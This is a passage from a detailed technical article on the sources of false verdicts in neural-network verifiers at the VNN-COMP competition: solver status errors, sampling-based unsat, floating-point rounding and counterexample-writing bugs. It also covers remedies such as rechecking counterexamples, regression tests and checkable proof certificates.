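3. It passed this problem to Gurobi, the commercial solver, which looked for values that satisfied every constraint.
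4. If Gurobi reported "infeasible", meaning that no such values exist, Marabou returned unsat.

The problem was that Gurobi could report "infeasible" on problems where the developers expected counterexamples. On this account, Marabou correctly read a wrong status from Gurobi, rather than mistaking a timeout or an error for a proof. A note above the ViT results attributes the fault to "an issue in Gurobi".

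Gurobi may not be to blame for the false unsat, because Marabou may have given it an incorrect problem. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool translates a network for Gurobi. Marabou can encode piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, either exactly or loosely, but it can encode other functions only loosely. A loose encoding allows everything the real function can do and some things it can't. If even the loose problem has no solution, the real network has no counterexample, so a loose encoding cannot by itself cause a false unsat. Either Marabou's translation left out something the network can do or Gurobi missed a solution, and the published accounts don't establish which.

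*SoundnessBench* tested the 2023 version of Marabou on vision transformers with planted counterexamples, and Marabou returned unsat on 19 of 20 instances. Marabou's developers suspected a bug in how the tool interacts with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but *SoundnessBench* reports that the specific cause "remains unknown". The suspicion makes sense for transformers, because attention multiplies computed values together, which produces quadratic terms. But the same version also failed on a network with tanh neurons, which are smooth S-shaped functions. That network has no such products, so a bug in handling them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

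A verifier can handle a solver's answer correctly and still be wrong, because solvers sometimes return a wrong status. Leonard reported one such case in Gurobi versions 10.0.3 and 12.0.0 in *False positive on second-order cone feasibility problem*, a post on Gurobi's support forum. Gurobi's staff traced it to a bug and fixed it in version 12.0.1. Nobody has connected this bug to Marabou's errors, and it affected problems with no solution, whereas Marabou went wrong on problems that should have had one.

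Nobody has published a counterexample for any of the 200 competition instances. Since the proposers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, many of Marabou's verdicts may be correct, but after the later discovery there is no reason to treat them as proofs.

In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues reprint the note about Marabou, including the statement that its team was working on the problem. Marabou did not enter the ViT benchmark that year.

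### When the solver has no answer

A solver can also stop because it reaches its time limit, runs out of memory or encounters numerical problems. None of these outcomes shows whether a counterexample exists, so the tool should return "unknown" unless it can determine this another way.

It is easy to get this wrong when a property has several alternative violations. The tool then calls the solver once for each alternative and has to combine the answers. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, found a verifier that returned the status of whichever alternative it had checked last. In simplified form, the fault looks like this:

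```
for case in violations:
    status = solve(case)

if status == FEASIBLE:   return "sat"
if status == INFEASIBLE: return "unsat"
return "unknown"
```

Each pass through the loop overwrites the previous status. The safe version stops at the first violation and remembers any case it could not settle:

```
unsettled = False
for case in violations:
    status = solve(case)
    if status == FEASIBLE:   return "sat"
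    if status != INFEASIBLE: unsettled = True

if unsettled: return "unknown"
return "unsat"
```

The table shows what each version returns for a property with three alternatives.

| First | Second | Third | Faulty version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infeasible | infeasible | infeasible | unsat | unsat |
| feasible | infeasible | infeasible | unsat | sat |
| time limit | infeasible | infeasible | unsat | unknown |
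| infeasible | infeasible | time limit | unknown | unknown |

The second row shows a false unsat even though the solver found and reported the violation. In the third row, the tool reports a timeout as a proof. A developer could easily miss the bug in testing because the faulty version is correct whenever the property has only one possible violation.

Troxell and colleagues found this bug in their own tests, and nobody has tied it to a competition result. The competition reports don't list misread timeouts among the causes they give, although such a fault could have caused some of the unexplained errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives some evidence that misread timeouts aren't a common cause. In its experiment, verifiers had up to 900 seconds to check neural networks written as program code, and almost all the incorrect verdicts came within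 the first few seconds. If the tools had been mistaking timeouts for proofs, many of the errors would have come near the 900-second limit. The result doesn't rule out other misread outcomes, such as an immediate error, and most VNN-COMP tools are of a different kind from those in the experiment.

When a verifier fails, reporting an error is inconvenient for the user but safer than returning a wrong verdict, because an error cannot mislead anyone about the network. In March 2024, for example, a user complained on Marabou's page that some queries ended in "error" instead of a verdict.

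### Unsat without a proof

Some tools are designed to return unsat even when they have no proof. In 2022, CGDTest returned unsat when its search found no counterexample. SobolBox and NNV are more recent examples of tools that return unsat without proof.

#### SobolBox

SobolBox returns unsat when no violation fits between the lowest and highest outputs it has found by sampling and optimisation.

The weakness is that a network can have a narrow spike between the sampled points. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

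y = 20,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.30005) + ReLU(x − 0.3001)]

The output y is zero except between inputs 0.3 and 0.3001, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. The property to verify is that y stays below 0.5. A thousand random samples all miss the spike about 90 per cent of the time, and the optimiser then cannot find it because the output is flat around every sample. The tool computes an output range from 0 to 0 and returns unsat. A sound bounding method might need many splits on this network, but it could never discard the piece that contains the spike, because a correct upper bound there is at least 1.

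Sarthak Das, SobolBox's developer, made the tool use a different search method when the inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. In this mode it never returns unsat because, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, such a search "can't mathematically prove the property holds everywhere". The same is true of the search in the ordinary mode, but there SobolBox does return unsat. The special mode may explain SobolBox's improvement on SAT ReLU in 2026, since the inputs in that benchmark represent true-or-false values.

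#### NNV

NNV normally looks for counterexamples by simulation and then tries to compute a region that contains every possible output. For larger networks, its developers added a statistical method based on conformal prediction, which draws conclusions about new cases from a random sample.

The simplest form of conformal prediction runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the highest output. If one more input is drawn in the same way, all 1,000 outputs are equally likely to be the highest, so the new output has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the previous maximum. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the network's structure, which is why the method can handle very large networks.

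But an unsat verdict means that no input violates the property, and the guarantee is only about a random input. Suppose an output of 0.99 or more from the two-sensor network counts as a violation. The counterexamples then fill 0.01 per cent of the square, so a random input is safe more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but (1, 0) still violates the property. The difference can be much greater for images, because an attacker can look for a rare combination of changes to thousands of pixels that random noise would almost never produce.

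Kaulen and colleagues list the statistical method in their description of NNV for 2025, as do Ladner and colleagues for 2026, but the 2024 description doesn't mention it. NNV also moved to a machine with a graphics processor in 2025, after running on one without it in 2024, and only the statistical method uses a graphics processor. This suggests that the team meant to use the method in the competition, but neither report identifies which verdicts the method produced.

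The verdicts most likely to have come from a sampling method that overlooks rare violations are NNV's 190 implausible unsat verdicts on CIFAR-100 in 2025, where the networks have millions of parameters. An ordinary bug could also have produced them. A newer tool from the same university, n2v, entered in 2026 with a similar statistical mode, and its description doesn't say where the team used that mode either.

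#### Should such tools be allowed to return unsat?

There is a reasonable case for allowing statistical methods such as SobolBox. Exact methods often time out on large networks, and a statistical result is more useful to an engineer than no result. The competition requires a verdict, not a proof, and the organizers cannot tell from the word "unsat" how a tool reached it. Banning openly statistical methods might encourage teams to describe their tools less frankly. SobolBox also helps test the scoring by showing how many points a tool can earn without proving anything.

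The case against counting sampled results as proofs is stronger. The rules award 10 points for "property proven", and sampling cannot prove a property. The result files use the same word for SobolBox's sampled results as for a proof by α,β-CROWN. Unearned points also lower other tools' scores. A tool with strong statistical evidence but no proof can return "unknown" without penalty, and its developers can publish the statistics separately.

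### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier can use a sound method, implement it as intended and still be wrong because its arithmetic is inexact. The proofs behind most bounding methods assume exact real numbers, but verifiers mostly use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. If rounding lowers an upper bound, the bound may exclude outputs that the network can produce.

An extreme example makes the effect visible. Let x lie between 0 and 1 and let the network compute

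h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)
y = h − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel and y equals x, so the highest output is 1. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as a violation, the property is false.

Now suppose a verifier computes the upper bound in 32-bit arithmetic. It adds 1 to 16,777,216 and should get 16,777,217, but 32-bit arithmetic can store only even numbers at this size, so it rounds the result down to 16,777,216. After the subtraction, the upper bound on y is 0, and the verifier returns unsat.

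Whether this verdict is false depends on what "the network" means. The ideal network has a counterexample at x = 1. A computer that runs the network one step at a time in 32-bit arithmetic also rounds and always outputs 0, so the property holds. If the software first simplifies the network by cancelling the two constants, the output at x = 1 is 1, which violates the property again.

Verifiers can prevent this error by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, the verifier would round 16,777,217 up to 16,777,218 and get an upper bound of 2 for y. That bound is loose but correct, and the tool would not return unsat. Rounding this way makes bounds slightly looser at every step, so a tool may need more splits or may fail to prove a true property.

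PyRAT's team, from the French research institute CEA-List, claims this kind of protection most clearly among the competition's entrants. It has described the tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic every year since 2023, though the 2023 and 2026 descriptions limit the claim to ordinary processors. Until 2025, PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, which it can use to speed up its analysis, so the guarantee may not cover all of that year's verdicts.

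Even if a verifier rounds outward at each step, its bounds may not hold for every deployment of the network. They contain the exact result and the result of a computer that performs the same operations in the same order, but a computer that adds the numbers in a different order may get a result slightly outside them.

In practice, rounding errors are usually small. Real networks rarely contain constants like 16,777,216, and the earlier estimate for a sum of 3,072 terms put the typical error at a few millionths. If the total error in a final bound is that small, the verifier can miss only counterexamples that pass the threshold by a few millionths or less. Those counterexamples are also the most likely to fail the organisers' check, so the competition is poorly suited to detecting such errors. However, later layers can magnify an early error, and someone who understood a tool's rounding could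 design a network to cause a false unsat.

α,β-CROWN's description makes no claim of floating-point soundness, yet the tool had only one incorrect result from 2024 to 2026. That suggests rounding is a minor cause of the errors the competition can see. Recent research is more worried. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that many tools still handle floating-point arithmetic incorrectly, with potentially catastrophic consequences in safety-critical uses. It adds that nobody has proposed a solution, which is hard to square with PyRAT's claim. Troxell and colleagues also report several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

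External solvers have their own numerical tolerances. Gurobi normally accepts a binary variable as 0 or 1 if it is within 0.00001 of either value. Suppose a tool uses the constraint h ≤ 1,000d to force a neuron's output h to zero when the binary variable d is 0. The solver may accept d = 0.00001, which lets h reach 0.01, and can then return a solution that the real network cannot produce. A tool that submits this solution without first checking it on the network will submit an invalid counterexample.

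Another approach is to verify the program that will actually run, including its order of operations and rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests tools that do this. They also returned incorrect verdicts, reporting some safe programs as unsafe and some unsafe programs as safe, so modelling the arithmetic precisely does not protect a tool from other faults.

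### Writing the answer

A tool that has found a counterexample has to express it in terms of the original network, which can be difficult because verifiers often rewrite a problem before solving it. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou merges variables it finds to be equal, removes constant ones and renumbers the rest. It therefore has to keep a list that connects the new numbers to the old ones. If that list contained a mistake, the tool could find a real violation but assign its values to the wrong variables.

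Agate combines the network and the property into a single model, searches that model for a violation, and then uses a separate post-processor to prepare the counterexample for submission. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug in the post-processor produced invalid counterexamples in 2026 and contributed to the tool's poor result.

Shriver doesn't describe the bug, but an invented example shows how small such a bug can be. Suppose an input may range from 0.2 to 0.4, and the tool searches on a scale from 0 to 1. It finds a violation at 0.95 on its own scale, which corresponds to 0.39. If the post-processor doesn't convert the number, the file contains 0.95, which the organisers reject because it lies outside the region. The same thing happens on every instance where the tool finds a violation, so one missing line of code can lead to hundreds of penalties even if the tool never produces a false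 proof.

Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to catch similar ones. Agate was an early version written by a developer without institutional support, but established teams have made comparable mistakes. α,β-CROWN lost points in 2022 because it didn't save a file, and NeuralSAT and CORA lost far more points in 2024 because they used an unexpected format.

A single fault may have caused all 27 penalties that NNV received in 2023 on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft components. Four other tools each solved all 62 instances, with 35 unsat and 27 sat verdicts. NNV received credit for 23 unsat verdicts and no sat verdicts, and its number of penalties equals the number of sat instances. This suggests that the fault affected every instance with a counterexample. NNV could have written the counterexamples incorrectly or returned false unsat verdicts, but Brix and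 colleagues don't give a cause.

### Explained and unexplained errors

The official lists for the main ranking from 2023 to 2026 contain 18 entries in which a tool had at least one incorrect result that year. These entries total 2,055 incorrect results, using the zero-tolerance count for 2025.

| Published explanation | Tools and years | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples written wrongly or in an unexpected format | NeuralSAT 2024, CORA 2024, Agate 2026 | 1,337 |
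| Method can return unsat without a proof | SobolBox 2025 and 2026 | 57 |
| Parsing fault, but on a benchmark without penalties | NeuralSAT 2023 | 35 |
| None | 12 entries | 626 |

The first two rows attribute more to the listed causes than the evidence supports. Shriver says only that the bug contributed to Agate's result, and CORA's score remained low after the organisers corrected for the format. SobolBox's method can explain its false unsat verdicts, but at least half of its errors in 2025 were probably sat verdicts with invalid counterexamples.

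The causes in the first and third rows are ordinary software faults. So is a mistake in combining solver statuses, since the mathematics is sound and the program doesn't follow it. *DelBugV* (2023), which presents a method for shrinking a failing test case until developers can find the bug, likewise notes that verification techniques are usually sound in theory but mistakes in the code lead to wrong answers. Using samples in place of proofs is a mathematical problem, because even a perfect implementation would return false unsat verdicts. Rounding is partly mathematical, since the proof applies to exact numbers but the program computes with inexact ones.

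The table omits Marabou's 200 verdicts on ViT, which are only partly explained, because the organisers never penalised them. Marabou also has the largest entry with no explanation, 403 incorrect results in 2024. NeuralSAT's 94 and nnenum's 58 in 2026 come next. The other nine entries range from 1 to 35 errors and include the only two that α,β-CROWN has had since 2023.

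## What can tool builders and organisers do to prevent incorrect verdicts?

Most of the penalties with a known cause came from counterexamples that tools wrote out incorrectly. Tools could have caught these mistakes with little effort by running the network once more before answering. False unsat verdicts are harder to prevent. Several checks can find particular faults behind them, but only a proof that a separate program can check would catch nearly all false unsat verdicts, and such proofs still require a lot of computation.

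### Checks before the tool answers

A tool that has found a counterexample can write it to the file, read it back and repeat the organisers' check on the original network before reporting it. The check has to start from the file because a test on the values in memory would not have detected that α,β-CROWN failed to save a file in 2022, and it might have missed the bug in Agate's post-processor. If the check fails, the tool can keep searching or return unknown, which carries no penalty.

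Running the network once more takes very little time compared with a search. On ACAS Xu in 2026, Agate had 85 correct unsat verdicts and 46 penalties, which gave it −6,050 points and a benchmark score of 0. If it had returned unknown in those 46 cases, it would have earned 850 points and a benchmark score of 45.7.

Teams should read the file with the organisers' program if they can. NeuralSAT and CORA lost points in 2024 because of an unexpected format, and a reader written by the tools' own developers would probably have accepted that format and missed the problem.

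The safe loop in the previous section returns unsat only if the solver reports "infeasible" for every alternative violation. This prevents errors from misread timeouts and overwritten statuses. It would not have helped Marabou on the vision transformers, where Gurobi did report "infeasible". *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) had already warned that a linear solver using floating-point arithmetic may wrongly report that a solvable system has no solution.

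Developers can investigate an incorrect verdict if they know a counterexample. They run the network on it, record the value of every neuron, and substitute these values into the problem they gave the solver. If the values satisfy every constraint, the solver missed a solution; otherwise, the translation wrongly excluded something the network can do. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*, and this test could show whether the fault was in the Gurobi solver or in Marabou's translation.

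### Tests with and without known answers

A regression test is a stored case that developers rerun after every change. Even the two-sensor network from the first section, whose highest output is exactly 1, gives four useful tests.

| Violation | Correct verdict | A fault this test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.9 | sat | upper bounds that are too low |
| y ≥ 1 | sat | reading ≥ as > |
| y > 1 | unsat | reading > as ≥ |
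| y ≥ 1.25 | unsat | ignoring the limits on the inputs |

For the first test, developers have to switch off the search for counterexamples. Otherwise the search finds the input (1, 0) and the tool returns sat before it uses the faulty bounds. Known-answer benchmarks with hidden counterexamples avoid this problem on larger networks. *SoundnessBench* reports that the verifiers' searches missed most of its counterexamples, so the verifiers had to rely on their bounds. The paper recommends running the benchmark after any major change to a tool.

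Tool builders can run some tests without knowing the correct verdict. For example, the order in which a property lists its alternative violations should never affect the verdict. The faulty loop in the previous section returns unsat if the only real violation comes first and sat if it comes last, so running the same property again with the order reversed would expose the bug.

Developers can also compare two verifiers. When they disagree, *DelBugV* runs the network on the input from the tool that returned sat. If the input violates the property, the tool that returned unsat is faulty; otherwise, the tool that returned sat is. *DelBugV* then shrinks the failing case, because a bug is much easier to find in a small network, and uses the other tool as a reference. When the faulty tool is the one that returned sat, the reference can also be wrong, because the instance may really be sat even though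 the submitted input doesn't violate the property.

### Comparing sampled runs with computed bounds

ACT, the entry from the University of New South Wales, tests its bounds against actual runs of the network. Ladner and colleagues attribute the method to *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency* (2026), by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, who is on ACT's team.

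The method works because correct bounds must contain every value the network can produce from inputs in a given region. The tool samples inputs from that region, runs the network on them, and compares the results with the bounds it has computed. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong.

Suppose a tool has the bug from the first section, which halves every upper limit on a hidden neuron. The table compares the tool's bounds for the whole square with a run on the input (0.8, 0.1).

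| Value | Correct bounds | Bounds with the bug | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0.7 |
| h₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0 |
| y | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | 0.7 |

The value of h₁ exceeds its upper bound, which exposes the bug. Checking only the output would not have revealed it here, because the network's output is in fact at most 1. It is therefore worth comparing the values of hidden neurons, as well as the output, with their bounds.

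h₁ or h₂ exceeds 0.5 for a quarter of the inputs in the square, so a few random samples will almost certainly find the bug. Only one per cent of the inputs are counterexamples when the threshold is 0.9. The comparison also works when the property is true and the verdict happens to be right, and it doesn't need a second verifier or a known answer.

Checking bounds against sampled values can still miss faults. If the correct bounds are loose, a wrong upper bound may be lower than the correct one and still lie above every sampled value. Splitting also makes sampling harder, because a piece defined by the states of many neurons may contain very few of the inputs that a random search tries, and some pieces contain none. Developers also have to allow for rounding, and a generous allowance can hide a small error.

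ACT had ten incorrect results in 2026, seven on the distribution-shift benchmark and three on ACAS Xu. At least two of the ACAS Xu errors were probably unrelated to bounds. Three other tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with 139 unsat and 47 sat verdicts. ACT received credit for 46 sat verdicts, so at least two of its three penalties were on unsat instances, where it must have returned sat without a valid counterexample. Rerunning the counterexample can prevent this kind of error, but comparing samples with bounds cannot.

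### Proving the bounding rules in advance

Developers can also prove that a bounding rule is correct before any tool uses it. Every verifier has a rule for each operation in a network, such as the straight line above ReLU in the first section, u(z − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this is (z + 1)/2. If a programmer swaps l and u, it becomes (z − 1)/2, which is not an upper bound because it is 0 at z = 1, where ReLU is 1.

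*ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a small language for writing such rules and an automatic check of their soundness. To test the check, the researchers planted random bugs in existing verifiers' rules for every operation. They replaced plus with minus or "max" with "min", used an upper limit in place of a lower one, called the wrong function, or referred to the wrong neuron. The check detected the unsoundness every time, usually in less than a second for basic operations.

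ProveSound, a later version described in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), applies the rule to a symbolic network, whose values are unknowns instead of numbers. This network represents every real network up to a certain size, so if the rule is sound for it, the rule is sound for all of them. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values that developers can turn into a concrete network on which the rule fails. They can keep that network as a regression test.

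The proof covers only the rule as written in the special language. A team that rewrites the rule as fast code for a graphics processor can introduce a bug, so it still needs to compare that code with sampled runs.

### A shared language and a shared test platform

The organisers can prevent some errors for all teams at once. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing rules. Its developers also provide parsers for languages including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, so teams that use these parsers do not have to rely on their own interpretation of the format.

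All 24 regular-track benchmarks came with properties in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of these and fell back on the older version when they could not. The old parsers therefore remained in use, with any bugs they contained. Agate used its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities. The organisers aim to move entirely to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027, which would remove the fallback but not force teams to adopt the shared parsers.

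A shared parser also has a drawback, because a bug in it could make every tool misread a property in the same way and return the same wrong verdict. If each team writes its own parser, a mistake in one tends to produce conflicting verdicts that somebody notices.

In 2026 the organisers also published their evaluation platform, the software that installs each tool and runs it on the benchmarks. A team can now set it up on its own server, where it runs the same steps inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment. The organisers published it mainly because letting everybody test on rented machines was expensive, but it should also reduce mistakes. A team can do a full rehearsal after its last change and then apply the organisers' public scoring scripts to the results. This would probably have revealed Agate's last-minute bug. A rehearsal is less useful for borderline counterexamples,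 since the team's processor may round differently from the competition's.

The organisers already run every tool on trivial networks to measure its startup time. With little extra work, they could also include a network with an obvious counterexample, check immediately whether the tool reports it in the right format, and warn the team before the scoring.

Ladner and colleagues also list "more rigorous soundness evaluation" among their ideas for future competitions and repeat the 2025 plan to explore using known verdicts where they exist.

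### Vibecheck and the meaning of a clean record

Vibecheck came second in 2026 with no incorrect results, although an AI system wrote much of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI what you want instead of writing the code yourself. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation and an outside solver, with a branch-and-bound method for graphics processors that they call "maybe new".

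Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool that came eleventh and had 58 incorrect results.

The record is strong evidence about Vibecheck's 1,161 sat verdicts, because the organisers ran the network on each counterexample. For its 1,947 unsat verdicts, the record only shows that no other tool refuted them. If each unsat verdict independently had a 0.15 per cent chance of being false and exposed, a tool would still avoid any penalty about one time in twenty. If other tools expose only one false verdict in ten, that chance corresponds to about 30 false verdicts among the 1,947. Errors from a single bug are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

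Other results make it less likely that Vibecheck has a large hidden problem. On CIFAR-100, it returned unsat on 125 instances, two fewer than α,β-CROWN, whereas NNV's suspicious total the year before was 190. On SoundnessBench, Vibecheck solved 53 of the 60 instances and made no errors. But the benchmarks are public and many have hardly changed for years, so developers can keep adjusting a tool until it does well on them. A lack of errors on these benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that a tool will be correct on a different kind of network.

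The description of Vibecheck in the competition report doesn't explain how Wehbe and Bak tested it. An AI agent can write tests quickly, but if it misunderstands a rule, it may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. Outside checks are therefore especially valuable for code that no person has read closely. ONNX Runtime provides such a check for sat verdicts, and a proof can provide one for unsat verdicts.

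### Proofs that a separate program can check

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to produce proofs. When this version returns unsat, it also outputs a certificate of the kind described in the first section, which is a tree of splits with evidence for each final piece. A separate program then checks the certificate. If every piece passes, the verdict no longer depends on the correctness of the thousands of lines of code that found the proof.

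#### One case split

The two-sensor network gives an example of this evidence. Suppose a violation means y ≥ 1.25, so the correct verdict is unsat, and the verifier splits on the first hidden neuron.

If h₁ is active, x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The second neuron's input is then zero or negative, so h₂ = 0. The verifier reports that no input in this case can produce a violation. As evidence, it lists the relevant facts and gives each one a weight.

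| Fact | Rearranged | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x₁ − x₂ | h₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| h₂ = 0 | h₂ = 0 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | x₁ − 1 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.25 | 1.25 − h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |

The checker multiplies each line by its weight and adds the results. The variables cancel, leaving 0.25 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The facts therefore cannot all be true, and the case contains no violation. The case in which h₁ is inactive works the same way with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so the two cases cover every input.

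The weights are all 1 here, but they vary in larger networks. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding good ones takes a long search.

Now suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a buggy tool returns unsat. The same sum gives −0.1 ≤ 0, which is true, so the checker finds no contradiction and rejects the proof. No other weights would produce a contradiction, because the input (1, 0) satisfies all the constraints. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, states that suitable weights exist exactly when the constraints have no common solution.

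This check would expose false unsat verdicts whether they came from a bad bound, a solver error or a sampling method that proves nothing. Tools could also no longer earn points by guessing unsat. The check could still miss a false verdict if the checker and the verifier use the same faulty parser, since the proof would then be a correct proof of the wrong property. A rejected proof doesn't establish that the verdict is false, because the tool may have made a mistake only in writing the proof.

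#### Trusting the checker

The checker can also have bugs, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains that the checker mostly walks through the tree and adds up linear expressions. It never has to divide, so rounding errors are less likely to cause problems. If rounding caused the verifier to return a wrong unsat, the check fails at one of the final pieces and the user gets a warning.

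*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker that calculates with exact numbers. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so developers can prove things about the checker itself. Exact calculation makes checking slower, so the checker offers several modes that balance reliability and speed differently. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later proved that their checker is sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

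#### Which tools can produce proofs

Marabou has the longest series of publications on proofs, but it did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. Among current entrants, NeuralSAT is well placed to produce proofs. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how NeuralSAT borrows its search method from satisfiability solvers. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and avoids it later. These records can help explain why a property holds. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer of NeuralSAT's team have since published *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*, which Ladner and colleagues cite as part of a growing body of research.

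Newer projects include certificates from the start. The verifier *ny*, from alabsystems, can output a certificate in exact fractions that an outside program can replay, though only for proofs its developers call "eligible". TorchLean's *Verification* describes a system built in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In this system, the verifier, the checker and the soundness proofs all use the same definition of the network, which reduces the risk that they describe slightly different networks.

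#### Proof size and graphics processors

Proofs can be very large. A counterexample is always short, because it has one number for each input, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every true property. Finding a way would settle whether the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, a major open question in computer science. In Marabou, proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a full proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

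During the search, a verifier derives many facts, such as h₂ = 0 in the example, and it can shorten its proof by deleting those that no final piece uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to remove these facts and then look for further dependencies to cut. Its best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

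That overhead is modest, but it applies to a verifier that already produces proofs. The leading competition tools process thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor and discard each piece as soon as its bound is good enough. To produce a proof, they would have to save evidence for every piece. With a million final pieces and one 32-bit weight per neuron, the evidence would take 1.2 gigabytes for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and 400 gigabytes for a network with 100,000. A tool could save only the splits and let the checker recompute the weights, but the checker would then have to do much of the verifier's work, making it slower and more complicated.

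Moving the whole task into a theorem prover is even harder. Daggitt (2026), one of the developers of VNN-LIB 2.0, warns that just writing a network down in a theorem prover may crash the prover. Networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and the machine-learning library PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operator.

#### Smooth functions and rounding

The certificate in the example works because a ReLU network becomes linear once the state of every neuron is fixed. Functions such as sigmoid, and the attention layers in vision transformers, stay curved no matter how often the verifier splits the problem. A proof for them has to include straight lines that bound each curve from above and below, and the checker has to confirm that they do. Many of these functions also produce values that no fraction can express exactly, so a checker that uses exact fractions has to work with upper and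 lower bounds on those values.

The verifier can compute the weights with fast, inexact arithmetic, because the checker recomputes the sum. If slightly wrong weights leave a tiny multiple of x₁ uncancelled, the checker can limit its effect by using the fact that x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and that effect is far too small to remove a contradiction as large as 0.25. Only cases with a very small contradiction need more accurate weights. Another approach is to account for rounding in the verifier's own calculation. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes JET, a solver for graphics processors that does this, after preliminary experiments found unsoundness in several leading verifiers.

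Rounding in the network itself is harder to deal with, because an exact proof applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, while the organisers run the network with rounding. One team could submit a valid proof and another a valid counterexample for the same instance. Under the 2026 rule, the counterexample would take precedence even though the proof contains no mistake, so the organisers would need a new rule for such cases before making proofs compulsory.

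Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal and give no date. The organisers could start with the networks that existing methods suit best. Six of the 2026 regular-track benchmarks, including safeNLP and ACAS Xu, consist of fully connected ReLU networks and together contain 1,658 of the 3,373 instances. Extra points for checked proofs on these benchmarks would give teams a reason to produce them without excluding tools that can't yet do so.
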